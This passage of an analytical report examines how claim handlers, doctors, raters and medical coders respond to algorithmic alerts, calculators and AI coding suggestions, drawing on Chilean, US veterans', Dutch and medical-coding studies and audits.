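If the panel's own standards stayed the same, about half of the extra refusals replaced approvals that it would have withdrawn a day later anyway. In those cases, the alert saved the panel some work and avoided a reversal, but the final decision was the same. The other two workers in every 100 lost coverage they would have kept, so whether the alert improved final decisions depends on whether those refusals were correct. Some of these workers may have had wrongly approved claims that the panel would have missed because it ran out of time, while others may really have been hurt at work. Alé-Chilet and colleagues do not estimate the effect on final coverage, and the two estimates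 behind the table are so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero or well above two in every 100.

The 63% may also be too high. In the pilot clinics, reversals of diagnoses without an alert rose by 0.9 points relative to the other clinics. This could be chance, though the rise was slightly larger, and harder to dismiss as chance, among doctors with more than 30 visits before the pilot. It could also be that when doctors approve fewer doubtful cases with alert diagnoses, the panel gets further down its list and has time to reverse other approvals. The researchers' third step would then count those extra reversals as a benefit of the alert. Without that step, reversals of alert diagnoses fell by 1.0 point, about a third, and approvals fell by 2.8 points, so final coverage still fell by almost two workers in 100.

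### Whether the panel is a fair judge

The researchers call the panel "impartial". Its members knew about the pilot but not which cases had carried a message. They could have guessed, though, because the message depended on the diagnosis and the head doctor knows which diagnoses the clinic usually refuses.

A bigger problem is that the model behind the alert learned from coverage decisions at ACHS, where the panels had the last word. If ACHS had been too strict about back pain for years, the alert would have steered new doctors towards the same strictness, and the panels would have agreed with them. Reversals would have fallen even if every additional refusal were wrong. The fall in reversals therefore shows that doctors moved closer to management's view of what ACHS should cover, which was the purpose of the alert.

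Management's view may differ from a neutral one because ACHS pays for what it covers. In another study of workers' compensation, *Doctors as Gatekeepers in Social Insurance*, Cabral and Dillender (2025) found that insurers are more likely to dispute claims involving more generous doctors. Some conditions may have no settled view to compare with. Escobar et al., in *Capacidad predictiva de un cuestionario clínico para identificar la propensión a enfermedades*, note that people often challenge the precision and objectivity of the Chilean process for deciding whether a mental illness is work-related.

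A wrongful refusal hurts the worker most. He loses up to three days' pay and his place in the ACHS network, and he could lose a disability pension if the injury turns out to be permanent. Ordinary health coverage has to pay for treatment that ACHS should have provided. His employer may gain, because a company's premium depends partly on its accident history. The panel has a reason to look for wrongful approvals, which cost ACHS money, but no similar reason to look for wrongful refusals.

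### Why the doctors changed their decisions

Doctors might refuse more often because the alert taught them something or because they did not want to go against it. Alé-Chilet and colleagues built a model to tell these apart. In simplified form, the value a doctor gets from approving a case, compared with refusing it, is

*U* = *p* + *λ* + *ν*

Here *p* is the doctor's estimate of the probability that the injury is work-related, *λ* is her general leaning towards approval, and *ν* is anything else specific to the case. The leaning could come from sympathy for patients or worry about how a mistake would affect her. An alert can change *p*, *λ* or both.

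The estimate *p* comes from experience. A doctor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen *a* work-related cases and *b* others, and then updates it:

*p* = (*a* + *C* + *R*) / (*a* + *b* + *N*)

*N* is the number of cases she has decided, *C* is the number she approved without anyone objecting, and *R* is the number she refused and later learned she should have approved. An alert works as if she had also seen her colleagues' cases.

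Suppose *a* and *b* are both 5, and a new doctor has decided ten cases, five of them work-related. Her estimate is 10/20, or 50%. If the alert in effect adds 1,000 of her colleagues' cases, 200 of them work-related, her estimate falls to 210/1,020, or about 21%. A doctor who has already seen 1,000 such cases, 200 of them work-related, estimates about 20% both before and after the alert. So if doctors respond to the information, the newest should respond most. If they respond to pressure, experience should matter less, and the doctors who used to approve the most should change the most.

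Approvals fell more among experienced doctors, by about 1.6 points more for each additional year at ACHS. Doctors who had been generous before the pilot also reduced their approvals more, and the panel's reversals of their decisions fell more. According to the paper's abstract, the alert worked both by informing doctors and by changing their preferences, but the result on experience is evidence against the first explanation.

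The result on generosity is harder to interpret than it appears in the model. A doctor may have approved more claims than her colleagues because she did not know how strict they were, in which case she had more to learn from the alert. Comparing doctors by experience is a better test of whether they learn from it. A doctor who has worked at ACHS for years hardly needs an alert to know how it treats back pain, but she may take the alert as a sign that management is watching. If so, she might follow it just as readily when it is wrong.

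The formula also shows how a one-sided panel can mislead both doctors and software. *R* counts only the wrongful refusals that a doctor hears about, and the panel reports hardly any. Suppose 40 of 100 injuries with some diagnosis are work-related, and doctors approve 30 of them and wrongly refuse ten. If nobody corrects those ten, ACHS's records will show a rate of 30%, and a model trained on them will give the next doctors the same figure. If its alert leads them to refuse five more valid claims, the records will show 25%, and an updated model's warning will seem even better justified.

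### Fraud scores and the people who follow them up

A fraud score is also a warning against paying, but it usually leads to an investigation first. *Detecting Insurance Fraud with Isolation Forests* (Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, 2021) describes how this works at a medium-sized German car insurer. A rule-based system gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, which the handler always sees. The handler decides whether to refer the claim to a special investigation unit, and may refer one with a low score or let one with a high score through. Handlers referred between 0.9% and 3.2% of claims, depending on the type of damage. Of 10,174 claims from the first seven months of 2020, the unit identified 52 as fraudulent.

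When fraud is this rare, most of the claims flagged by even a good score are honest. A score might flag 90% of fraudulent claims and only 5% of honest ones. If those 52 were the only fraudulent claims, it would flag 47 of them along with 506 honest claims. A handler who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about eleven times in twelve, so the outcome depends heavily on how well she and the investigators can tell fraudulent claims from honest ones.

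The researchers wanted to find fraud that the existing rules missed. A supervised model learns from claims that investigators have already labelled, so it tends to detect the kinds of fraud they already know. An unsupervised model identifies unusual claims without labels. The researchers used an isolation forest, which picks a feature at random, such as a car's mileage, splits the claims at a random value, and repeats this until every claim is isolated. Unusual claims take fewer splits to isolate. In the researchers' illustration, a large claim for a car with high mileage took four splits, and an ordinary claim took ten.

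They built one forest to find inflated amounts and another to find staged accidents. Both scores helped predict which claims the unit would identify as fraud, even after accounting for the insurer's own score. The scores were particularly good at picking out claims that handlers had referred on their own suspicion despite a low official score. Handlers apparently noticed things that the rules missed, some of which software could also detect. But that analysis predicted referrals rather than confirmed fraud, so the software may also have reproduced some of the handlers' groundless suspicions.

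*Detecting insurance fraud using supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, 2023) reports a field experiment with an insurer in which both kinds of model found new fraudulent claims. The supervised model did well even though it had few known frauds to learn from. The two kinds of model used different information to find fraud, so the researchers recommend using them together. An insurer that relies on only one is likely to miss cases that the other would catch.

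The experiment compares models, so it cannot show whether investigators judge claims better when they have a score. It grades the models against people's decisions about which selected claims are fraudulent, so it cannot use those same decisions to grade the people. An investigator who knows that a model has flagged a claim may search harder and find real fraud, or may mistake an innocent inconsistency for a lie. The experiment would count either outcome as a success for the model. To tell the two apart, the insurer would have to compare investigators' verdicts on the same files with and without the score.

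The number of confirmed frauds also doesn't show how much fraud a score misses. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that insurers observe fraud only in claims they have investigated, and cites earlier work that corrected for this using data from an insurer that had investigated some claims at random. Suppose investigators examine the 200 highest-scoring claims out of 10,000 and confirm 40 frauds. They then examine 400 of the other 9,800 at random and confirm four. This suggests that there are about 98 frauds among the lower-scoring claims, and that the score catches fewer than a third of the total. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the insurer could not make one without the random sample.

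### Signs that an alert only changes the approval rate

An alert can change how much people approve without making their decisions more accurate. *The implementation of novel interventions*, from the Chilean research institute ISCI, describes a year-long trial with Fonasa, the country's public health insurer. Selected doctors received alerts and recommendations in the software they use to issue sick leave. A fall in the amount of leave alone would not show that such alerts improve decisions, because doctors might have refused leave to people who were fit to work, people who were ill, or both.

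The fall in reversals should first be compared with the fall in approvals. If approvals drop by 11% and reviewers reverse the same share of them as before, handlers have become stricter without getting better at finding weak claims. The Chilean doctors did get better at finding them, at least by their panel's standard.

Reviewing a random sample of refusals gives a more direct answer. Suppose offices without an alert refuse 650 of 1,000 claims, and an independent panel finds that 65 of those refusals were wrong. Offices with the alert refuse 690 of 1,000 similar claims, and the panel finds 95 wrong. The alert has added 30 wrongful refusals and prevented only ten wrongful approvals. The error rate among refusals may make this harm look small, because it rises only from 10% to 14%.

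An insurer could also test the alert on strong claims, using old cases with an alert diagnosis and overwhelming evidence of an accident at work, such as security footage of a fall. Handlers would review these cases with the alert switched on or off at random. Those who treat the alert as information about typical cases will still approve the claims. If approvals fall as much for strong claims as for doubtful ones, handlers are responding to the alert more than to the file. A large response from the most experienced handlers would also be concerning, because they have the least to learn about typical cases.

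The files may show the same thing without a special test. A handler who takes an alert as a reason to look more closely will ask the worker another question, phone the employer or request a document. If handlers refuse flagged claims more often than before, but the files contain no more questions, calls or documents, the alert was probably their only new reason to refuse.

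## Deciding a claim from a machine-made summary or calculation

The doctor who received the Chilean alert had examined the claim herself. A summary or calculation can replace part of that examination, because it gives the handler evidence that is already summarized or an amount that is already calculated. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses both for disability claims. Its inspector general, VA OIG, checked samples of the resulting decisions and found faulty tools and many wrong decisions. VA OIG did not compare handlers with and without a tool, so we can learn from its findings how such a system can fail, but not whether it makes people decide better or worse overall.

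The programme is large and increasingly automated. VA paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Government Executive (2026) reports that the administration's proposed 2027 budget includes $130 million for automation and AI to process these claims. A VA official told lawmakers that a trained employee still decides every claim, according to U.S. Medicine.

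### Blood pressure readings on a summary sheet

VA gives each disability caused by military service a rating from 0% to 100%, which determines the veteran's monthly payment. Veterans whose condition gets worse can claim a higher rating. In December 2021, VA began testing software on such claims for high blood pressure at its office in Boise, Idaho. VA chose high blood pressure because the rating depends on objective criteria, mainly blood pressure readings.

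Normally one employee gathers the evidence and another, the rater, decides the claim. In the test, software did the first search for evidence. It extracted blood pressure readings and medications from VA's treatment records and listed them on a summary sheet. Later it also extracted them from the veteran's claims folder. The sheet did not recommend a rating. It included a note that the software had not checked every source and that the rater had to check the others by hand.

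For VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), inspectors re-examined two random samples of 30 claims. They drew the second after managers told them the search software had changed.

| | December 2021 to May 2022 | June to September 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims completed in the project | 97 | 86 | 183 |
| Claims inspected | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Deficient summary sheets | 11 (37%) | 17 (57%) | 28 (47%) |
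| Wrong decisions | 8 (27%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (27%) |

The rise in deficient sheets could be due to chance in samples this small, but there is no sign that the changes helped. One sheet listed a reading from 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, and presented blood oxygen readings as blood pressure. Others omitted readings or medications, or listed the same evidence twice. Some included readings from an emergency room visit without mentioning the circumstances, although VA's manual requires the rating to reflect the veteran's usual condition. The software also could not search a system that holds records from the Department of Defense and doctors outside VA.

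A rater will probably notice a blood pressure reading dated 1902, but the sheet doesn't show when a reading is missing. In one case, the sheet listed two readings, one of them high enough for a higher rating. It omitted a third reading from the same day, which was in the treatment records and was too low for the higher rating. The rating depends on the "predominant" blood pressure, meaning the most common or prevailing level, and one high reading out of three does not meet that test. The rater appears to have used only the two readings on the sheet, and granted an increase that the evidence did not support.

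This is the inspection's clearest example of what looks like over-reliance. The rater had access to the missing reading and instructions to look for it, but nobody knows whether she would have found it if she had started without a sheet.

Raters told the inspectors that, despite the note, there was a risk of deciding claims from the sheet alone. They also found the sheet less helpful than expected, because they had to verify everything on it. Raters save little time if they check all the evidence as instructed, so one who saves a lot has probably stopped checking.

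### Guidance as the main cause of the errors

VA OIG attributed the wrong decisions mainly to the project's guidance. In December 2021, a project leader emailed the Boise office that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, if it was consistent with the other evidence and was not taken during a time of distress. VA's manual requires three readings at a disability examination for these claims. Raters said they would decide an automated claim differently from an ordinary one. One rater refused an increase based on a single reading, when the manual called for a medical examination first.

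VA's own reviewers later checked 35 automated claims that raters had decided on one reading and found that 27 (77%) needed correction. This supports the inspectors' explanation, but the summary sheet may also have contributed to the errors. Claims in the project came with both a sheet and a looser rule, and VA OIG does not report how many of the 16 wrong decisions involved a deficient sheet.

Separating the effect of the sheet from that of the email's rule would take four groups of claims. Suppose raters using the manual's rule get 12 of 100 claims wrong without a sheet and 14 with one, while those using the email's rule get 25 wrong without a sheet and 27 with one. In these invented figures, the sheet adds two errors per 100 claims and the email's rule adds 13. The inspectors saw only claims decided with both the sheet and the email's rule.

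The inspectors also had no ordinary claims for comparison. The 27% error rate can't be fairly compared with the 94.02% accuracy that VA reported for its claims processing in 2026, according to MeriTalk, because VA's figure comes from later years and a different review process, and is not specific to blood pressure. A fair comparison would have the same inspectors examine ordinary blood pressure claims from the same months. VA also reported that automated claims took an average of 25.1 days and ordinary ones 61.3, but an official acknowledged that the difference could be due to staff giving the automated claims priority.

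Whether all 16 decisions were wrong also depends on what counts as the correct decision. VA's lawyers advised that the law does not forbid raters from relying on a single reading. A medical opinion from VA's health service then concluded that one reading was not enough, and in January 2023 the offices involved agreed to require three. VA accepted the inspectors' findings, but a rater who followed the email was doing what her managers told her, so it would be a mistake to attribute her decision to a failure of human judgement or of the software.

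### How deficient sheets scored 100%

VA's internal reviewers had examined 167 of the 183 claims, and VA reported that the summary sheets were 100% accurate, including sheets that the inspectors found deficient. VA explained that its reviewers had noticed deficiencies and referred them to the project office, but the office counted only those caused by faulty automation logic. A sheet that omitted a reading could therefore count as accurate if the program had run as designed.

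A contractor took over the reviews and by January 2023 had found errors on all 37 sheets it examined. The tool's measured error rate was therefore 0%, 47% or 100%, depending on who checked it and what they counted. When a vendor quotes an accuracy rate for summaries, an insurer should ask how the vendor defines it. The most useful measure for claims work is the share of summaries with an omission or mistake that could change the decision.

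VA checked too few of the decisions themselves to reliably detect the problem. Its regular quality reviews covered three of the 183 claims and found no errors. If 27% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of three will contain no errors about 39% of the time.

The inspectors recommended that VA monitor the accuracy of both the sheets and the final decisions. VA agreed only in part, saying its decision support technology had no direct link to the accuracy of decisions. VA could not have known this without measuring both. VA OIG closed that recommendation in September 2025 and the last of its four recommendations in December 2025, more than two years after the report.

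### When raters override the software

VA's raters complete their decisions in a program that issues warnings and calculates ratings, and they can override either. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that raters did so about 50,800 times between April and September 2024. The inspectors judged a random sample of 244 overrides of five types. They counted an override as warranted if it followed VA's rules, and its written justification as valid if it gave a correct or reasonable basis for the action.

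| What the rater overrode | Estimated overrides | Sample | Unwarranted | Warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the rules limit repeat medical examinations | 660 | 137 | 73% | 2% |
| Warning against rating the same disability twice | 25,900 | 61 | 18% | 18% |
| Prompt to consider extra pay for a housebound veteran | 11,400 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
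| Calculated start date for payments | 160 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The last three types account for about 24,100 overrides, which VA OIG considers warranted. Of the other 26,600, it found that 9,900 (37%) were unwarranted or badly justified. About 4,700 of these were correct decisions with a poor explanation, and the remaining 5,200 were unwarranted. Given the sampling error, the true number of unwarranted overrides is probably between 3,000 and 7,300. So by the inspectors' standard, raters were right about 90% of the time when they overrode the software.

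Raters did worst with the warning about repeat examinations. One veteran was due a 100% rating for six months and 10% after that. The rater overrode the warning, left the 100% rating in place and ordered a needless repeat examination. The veteran was overpaid by about $16,000, and the examination cost about $490. Raters may misunderstand the rules on repeat examinations with or without a warning. In a separate review of scheduled repeat examinations, VA OIG estimated that 44% of the requests staff made when the scheduled date arrived were unwarranted.

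Most of the unwarranted overrides involved the warning about double rating, because raters overrode it so often. In one such case, a rater gave a veteran 30% for flat feet and another 10% for inflamed tissue in the soles, using the same foot pain to support both. But 82% of the overrides of this warning were warranted, so it often appears when the rater is right to continue. Making the warning more precise might prevent more errors than being stricter about overrides. VA has planned changes to the rules behind the warning.

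The true error rates could be higher than the zeros in the table. Ten correct overrides out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. In a 2025 evaluation, VA's own staff found that only about 64% of the overrides of calculated ratings they reviewed were accurate, while the inspectors approved all 24 in their sample. If the true figure were 64%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 24 would be less than 1 in 40,000, so the two groups must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. For repeat examinations, the inspectors had the lower figure. They found only 27% of overrides warranted, while VA's staff found 56% accurate.

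VA once had a process that could have settled such disagreements. From January 2018, quality teams at each office had to review overrides, tell raters which ones were wrong and monitor the corrections. VA removed the procedures for these reviews in February 2019 and the requirement to do them in July 2020. The lists of overrides had been hard to work with, partly because they included some that raters had already reversed. The quality teams had also found that most overrides were correct.

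The review screen stayed in the program, but many staff did not use it or know that it existed, and one office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. VA also had no written guidance on what a justification should contain. Some staff assumed their overrides were accurate because nobody had told them otherwise. VA has agreed to bring back individual reviews, with a target date of December 2026.

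Even perfect reviews of overrides would miss over-reliance, because it occurs when a handler accepts wrong advice. The inspectors sampled no accepted warnings or calculations. Suppose a calculator produces 1,000 ratings, 50 of them wrong, and raters override 30, 27 of them rightly and three wrongly. Reviewers who checked only the overrides would find that 90% were warranted. But the raters also accepted 23 wrong ratings, so the reviewers would miss 23 of the 26 errors in the final decisions. An insurer needs to sample both accepted and overridden advice.

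### A calculator that needed overriding

VA pays extra for severe disabilities such as blindness or the loss of limbs. The rules for this special monthly compensation are so complicated that VA requires raters to use a calculator and save the result in the file. In early 2024 VA had two versions of the calculator. The older one was a separate tool on VA's internal website, and raters had to copy its results by hand. The newer one was built into the rating program and filled in the fields automatically.

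VA OIG's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) examined an allegation that the newer of two calculators made mistakes. Inspectors entered combinations of disabilities into both and compared the results with the law. The newer calculator gave wrong answers for a wide range of combinations, while the older one was right in every case they tried. Most of the errors would have led to underpayments, of between $133 and $4,171 a month.

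For a veteran with very poor vision in one eye and only light perception in the other, the newer calculator showed no entitlement to the extra payment. The correct amount would have added $1,153.65 a month. A rater who accepted this result would have made a serious mistake while following the required procedure. For the loss of use of both feet and one hand, the calculator produced an error message instead, which was inconvenient but much safer because the rater had to find the answer another way.

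In October 2024, VA disabled the newer version and told raters to use only the older one. Officials could not determine what had caused the errors or when they began, because VA had converted the rules to a new format in 2023 and no longer had the old rules to compare. An insurer that keeps every version of its rules, and tests each on the same set of cases with known correct answers, could at least work out which claims to reopen.

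Nobody knows how many veterans lost money. The inspectors chose the combinations themselves, so the results do not give an overall error rate. Raters may also have noticed some mistakes or used the older calculator, and a second reviewer had to sign decisions above a certain level of compensation. But the second review may not help when the calculator wrongly shows that nothing is due, because the rater then has no award to send for a signature.

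Start dates for payments also show why a low number of overrides can be a bad sign. VA OIG's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans' Benefits Payments Should Take* (2025) examined claims related to a 2022 law that extended benefits to more veterans exposed to toxic substances. It estimated that raters had assigned the wrong start date in 24% of these claims, or about 31,400 of 131,000. Poor guidance and training contributed, as did two unreliable date calculators, one outdated and the other unable to account for recent changes in the law. In the later study of overrides, raters changed a calculated start date only about 160 times in six months, and they were right in all 12 sampled cases. They may have accepted many wrong dates or rarely used the calculator. VA OIG does not report how often they used it, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

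### Dutch assessors and a semi-automated calculation

In Dutch disability insurance, the rules expect people to adjust the calculation. Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, studied about 400,000 applications from 2006 to 2017. The benefit depends on how much of their earning power applicants have lost:

degree of disability = (1 − potential earnings now / earnings before) × 100

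Applicants below 35% get nothing, and the benefit rises in steps at 45%, 55%, 65% and 80%. To estimate potential earnings, an assessor enters the applicant's physical abilities, education and basic skills into a program, which searches a database for suitable jobs and ranks them by pay. The program cannot match jobs to an applicant's mental capacity or social skills, so the assessor must decide whether each job is feasible. She then selects the three best-paid feasible jobs. The median wage of those three jobs and the shortest of their working weeks determine the potential earnings.

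Suppose a man earned €15 an hour, and the program finds jobs with the same hours at €10.50, €10, €9.50 and €9.30. The median of the top three is €10, so his degree of disability is 33% and he gets no benefit. If the assessor excludes the best-paid job because he could not cope with angry customers, the median falls to €9.50. His degree of disability rises to 37%, and he qualifies for a benefit of 28% of his former pay. A woman with the same possible jobs who used to earn €20 an hour has a degree of disability of 50% even if no job is excluded. A low-paid worker therefore has to be more severely impaired to qualify for the same benefit.

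The researchers looked for signs that assessors respond to this. Under the formula, applicants with a higher degree of disability should on average have had higher former wages, and that average should rise smoothly, without a jump at 35%, where only the right to a benefit changes. But applicants just above 35% had earned €1.37 an hour (7%) less than those just below. The drop was €1.64 at the 45% threshold and €2.20 at 55%. The estimates at 65% and 80% were also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

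People just above the 35% threshold also had more functional limitations. This pattern would be expected if assessors were more willing to exclude jobs for low-paid applicants, which moves some of them above the threshold. To check that the formula itself didn't cause the jumps, the researchers repeated the wage test at 66 points where the benefit does not change. Only three showed significant jumps, about as many as would be expected by chance.

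The agency's records also list the jobs that assessors excluded. Among applicants whose final degree of disability was between 35% and 40%, assessors had raised the degree for 46.2% of those in the lowest third of former wages and 32.5% of those in the highest third. Without the exclusions, a quarter of this low-wage group would have fallen below the threshold and received nothing, compared with less than 5% of the high-wage group. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for diagnosis, education and functional limitations.

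Assessors also differed from one another. About a quarter were more lenient than average with low-wage applicants and stricter than average with high-wage ones, or the reverse. The researchers estimated that if a randomly chosen assessor had handled each case, low-wage applicants with a partial benefit would have had a 7% chance of losing it, and rejected high-wage applicants a 13% chance of gaining one. If the study's controls made the assessors' caseloads comparable, as these estimates assume, some applicants were granted or refused a benefit because of the assessor they happened to get.

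### When an adjustment is an error

The Dutch rules let an assessor exclude a job because the applicant cannot do it, but not because the applicant used to earn little. If the man in the example could not deal with angry customers, the exclusion corrects for something the program could not assess, but if he could, the assessor has replaced the insurance rule with her own idea of fairness. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues cannot tell which happened more often. In informal discussions, assessors said they were more likely to review the jobs of low-wage applicants near a threshold, and that this made the system fairer.

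Checking some cases more closely than others can be unfair even if every exclusion is correct. A better-paid applicant may be just as unable to face angry customers, but if nobody looks closely at his list, a job that requires this stays on it and his benefit is too low. An audit of only the exclusions would miss that error.

To check this, the agency could remove the former wage and the calculated degree of disability from a sample of files and give them to a second assessor. If she excludes the same jobs, the first assessor was probably correcting the program. If she keeps many of the jobs that the first assessor excluded for low-wage applicants, or excludes more jobs for high-wage applicants than the first assessor did, something other than feasibility influenced the first decision. In daily work, assessors can see how each exclusion changes the benefit, but the agency could ask them to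 judge the jobs before it shows them the result.

Giving more to low-paid workers may still be good policy. They may need the money more, and the researchers point out that the assessors' choices could increase the social value of the insurance. But if the government wants this, it can lower the threshold for low-paid workers, so that their benefit no longer depends on who assesses them. Similarly, VA could have adopted the one-reading rule for all blood pressure claims and put it in the manual. Instead, two veterans with identical records could get different decisions because only one had a claim in the project.

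Anyone scoring handlers against a calculation first has to decide which departures from the written rule count as errors. Otherwise, a program that applies the rule will appear more accurate than people who deliberately depart from it, even if the agency's managers would defend the departures. Before scoring starts, the evaluator can ask those managers to rule on a few typical departures, and then count only the ones they reject as errors.

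## Coding and auditing medical records with AI suggestions

A medical coder usually reads the clinical notes and assigns a code to each diagnosis and service, and these codes determine the price of the bill. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that tools that suggest codes for coders to review are already widespread, but that few independent studies have checked the accuracy of AI tools for medical notes and coding. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI. Only 11 concerned administrative work, and only four of those measured the quality of the output. Most of the coding studies find that suggestions save time, but they contain much less evidence on whether the codes are right.

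### How a wrong code changes a payment

Insurers often pay hospitals an amount that depends on the patient's diagnoses. Suppose the plan of the woman with the new knee pays $20,000 for the operation, or $27,000 if a serious second illness complicated her stay. Her record mentions kidney disease. If the disease affected her treatment, the coder should add it, and leaving it out costs the hospital $7,000. If it is only an old entry in her medical history, adding it overcharges the insurer by $7,000. Software can easily make the second mistake. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* that medical histories mix active and inactive conditions, so a model that relies on them may propose too many codes.

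In Medicare Advantage, codes also determine how much the government pays the insurer. Under this system, called risk adjustment, plans receive more for members with conditions such as diabetes, so they have coders search medical charts for qualifying conditions. Plans lose money when coders miss a code, and Medicare overpays when they submit one that the chart doesn't support.

*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from MedPAC, the body that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in the traditional programme. About $22 billion of that comes from coding, according to Health Capital's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope*, which reports MedPAC's estimate that coding still raises members' risk scores by roughly 4% after a standard correction. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*,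 a memo for an industry group, cites a government analysis that puts the coding gap at only 1.5–2%. Hospitals are also accused of raising their bills through coding, but the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the change in coding to older and sicker patients. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, but the dispute shows why a rise in codes after a tool arrives is weak evidence of better coding. The new codes could record illnesses that were previously overlooked or diagnoses that the medical records don't support.

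### A tool that highlights possible diagnoses

*Friend or Foe?* (Wang, Gao and Agarwal, 2024) studies an AI tool for risk adjustment coding at a publicly traded US company that codes charts for insurers. The healthcare data company Inovalon funded the work. The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the study in Wang's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency*.

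The charts averaged 35 pages, and coders spent about 13 minutes on each. The tool searched for words that might indicate a relevant condition. A machine learning model then estimated the probability that each sentence containing those words supported a valid code, and the tool highlighted the likely ones. The company set it to catch about 95% of valid codes. At that setting, about 30% of its highlights were correct, so coders had to reject most of them.

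The tool went live in July 2018. Managers gave it to 80 coders of widely varying seniority, choosing people who were likely to stay in the job. Another 468 coders worked without it. The company assigned charts at random, so coders could not pick the easy ones. The data cover 1,231,447 charts from July 2017 to October 2018, excluding the two months before the launch.

Wang's main estimate, which compares each coder with herself over time, is that the tool saved 1.62 minutes per chart, or 11% (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.7 minutes). A simple comparison of group averages gave 1.01 minutes, and a calculation that did not compare each coder with herself gave 0.56. More than half of the 1.01 minutes came from the coders without the tool slowing down. Their work had changed, because the share of their charts that needed Medicare's version of the codes rose from 30% to 67%, compared with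 a rise from 57% to 71% for the coders with the tool. Wang adjusted the main estimate for this, and also found that the coders with the tool got no faster at other kinds of coding, where they had no AI. The tool therefore probably saved time, but the saving could be well below 11%.

The study measured quality by the number of codes that coders found, provided that the error rate in the company's own reviews had not changed significantly. The tool added only 0.01 codes per chart, though given the margin of error, it could have reduced the number by several per cent or increased it by about a tenth. The company required coders to be right on more than 90% of the codes they reported, but a coder can meet that standard and still miss codes. The study therefore shows that coders with the tool worked faster without reporting noticeably fewer codes, but not that they coded more accurately.

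### Task experience and seniority

In the dissertation, coders with less than ten years in the job saved 2.14 minutes per chart, while those with ten or more saved no measurable time. The published article separates task experience, which is how much of this particular work a coder has done, from seniority, which is broader experience in the job and often brings wider responsibilities. Wang and colleagues found that coders with more task experience gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones, so the AI did not simply help beginners most.

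A coder who has spent two years on nothing but risk adjustment charts may therefore gain more from the AI's highlights than either a new recruit or a 15-year veteran who also trains staff. Practice probably helps because seven out of ten highlights are wrong. An experienced coder can dismiss a wrong one at a glance, but a beginner has to look into it.

The researchers attribute the smaller gain among senior coders to lower trust in the AI, which they think probably comes from the coders' broader responsibilities. According to *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, senior workers were more sensitive to the tool's imperfections and saw risks in relying on it. In the dissertation's survey and focus groups, senior coders complained more about the tool's errors. One said that coders still had to read the whole record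 after any passage was highlighted, whether or not the highlight was right.

Wang also ran a small test of how trust in the tool affects speed. Nine coders who had never used it worked on the same 100 charts, in three groups of three. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's highlights but was told to read everything anyway, and one checked only the highlights.

| Instructions | Minutes per chart | Codes found per chart |
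|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.37 | 1.61 |
| See highlights, read the whole chart | 21.78 | 1.64 |
| Check only the highlights | 8.45 | 1.51 |

Coders took 42% longer when they read both the highlights and the whole chart than when they worked without AI. This fits the idea that distrust cancels the tool's benefit, but the coders read both because they were instructed to, and the test did not measure their trust. All nine had less than ten years in the job, so none was senior by the dissertation's definition, and only the other evidence supports a link between seniority and distrust.

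The last column suggests that the senior coders may have been right to be cautious. Over 100 charts, checking only the highlights saved about eleven and a half hours compared with no AI, but found ten fewer codes. With three coders in each group, the difference could be due to chance, and some of the ten codes may not have been valid. Still, a loss of about 6% is close to what one would expect from a tool that misses 5% of codes. Wang puts the value of an average code at several thousand dollars, so ten valid codes would be worth far more than the hours saved. Before treating senior coders' caution as resistance to technology, a manager should find out what they catch on the pages without highlights.

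Length of service does not reliably predict how people will respond to advice. In Chile, the longest-serving doctors changed their coverage decisions most after the alert, but the longest-serving coders here saved the least time. In a study of only ten coders at a Taiwanese hospital, Dai and colleagues found that those with under ten years' experience were less satisfied with AI suggestions than those with over 25.

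### What newer coding tools do

The 2018 tool used a support vector machine, which predates large language models, and mainly showed coders where to look. Current tools can read a whole discharge summary and propose the codes. General-purpose language models did this poorly in 2024, but researchers have since improved them. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports that models which looked up examples before choosing a code often did better than physicians. GAO describes newer systems that assign codes without a coder. UC Davis Health uses this kind of software for radiology, and a manager there told TechTarget that it had been very successful with repetitive, high-volume work. Like automated approvals, these systems leave the harder cases to people, which makes human coders look slower and less accurate.

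Better suggestions should reduce the time coders waste on false highlights. But they also give coders less reason to open the record, because a finished list of codes looks more complete than a few highlighted sentences.

Trials of the newer suggestion tools confirm the time savings more clearly than any gain in accuracy. In late 2024, Dai and colleagues randomly rotated three AI models and manual coding among their ten coders. Across 10,688 discharge summaries, coders were faster with every model, and the researchers report that accuracy did not fall. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, withdrew to avoid using the AI, so the trial lost the person most likely to have shown no benefit.

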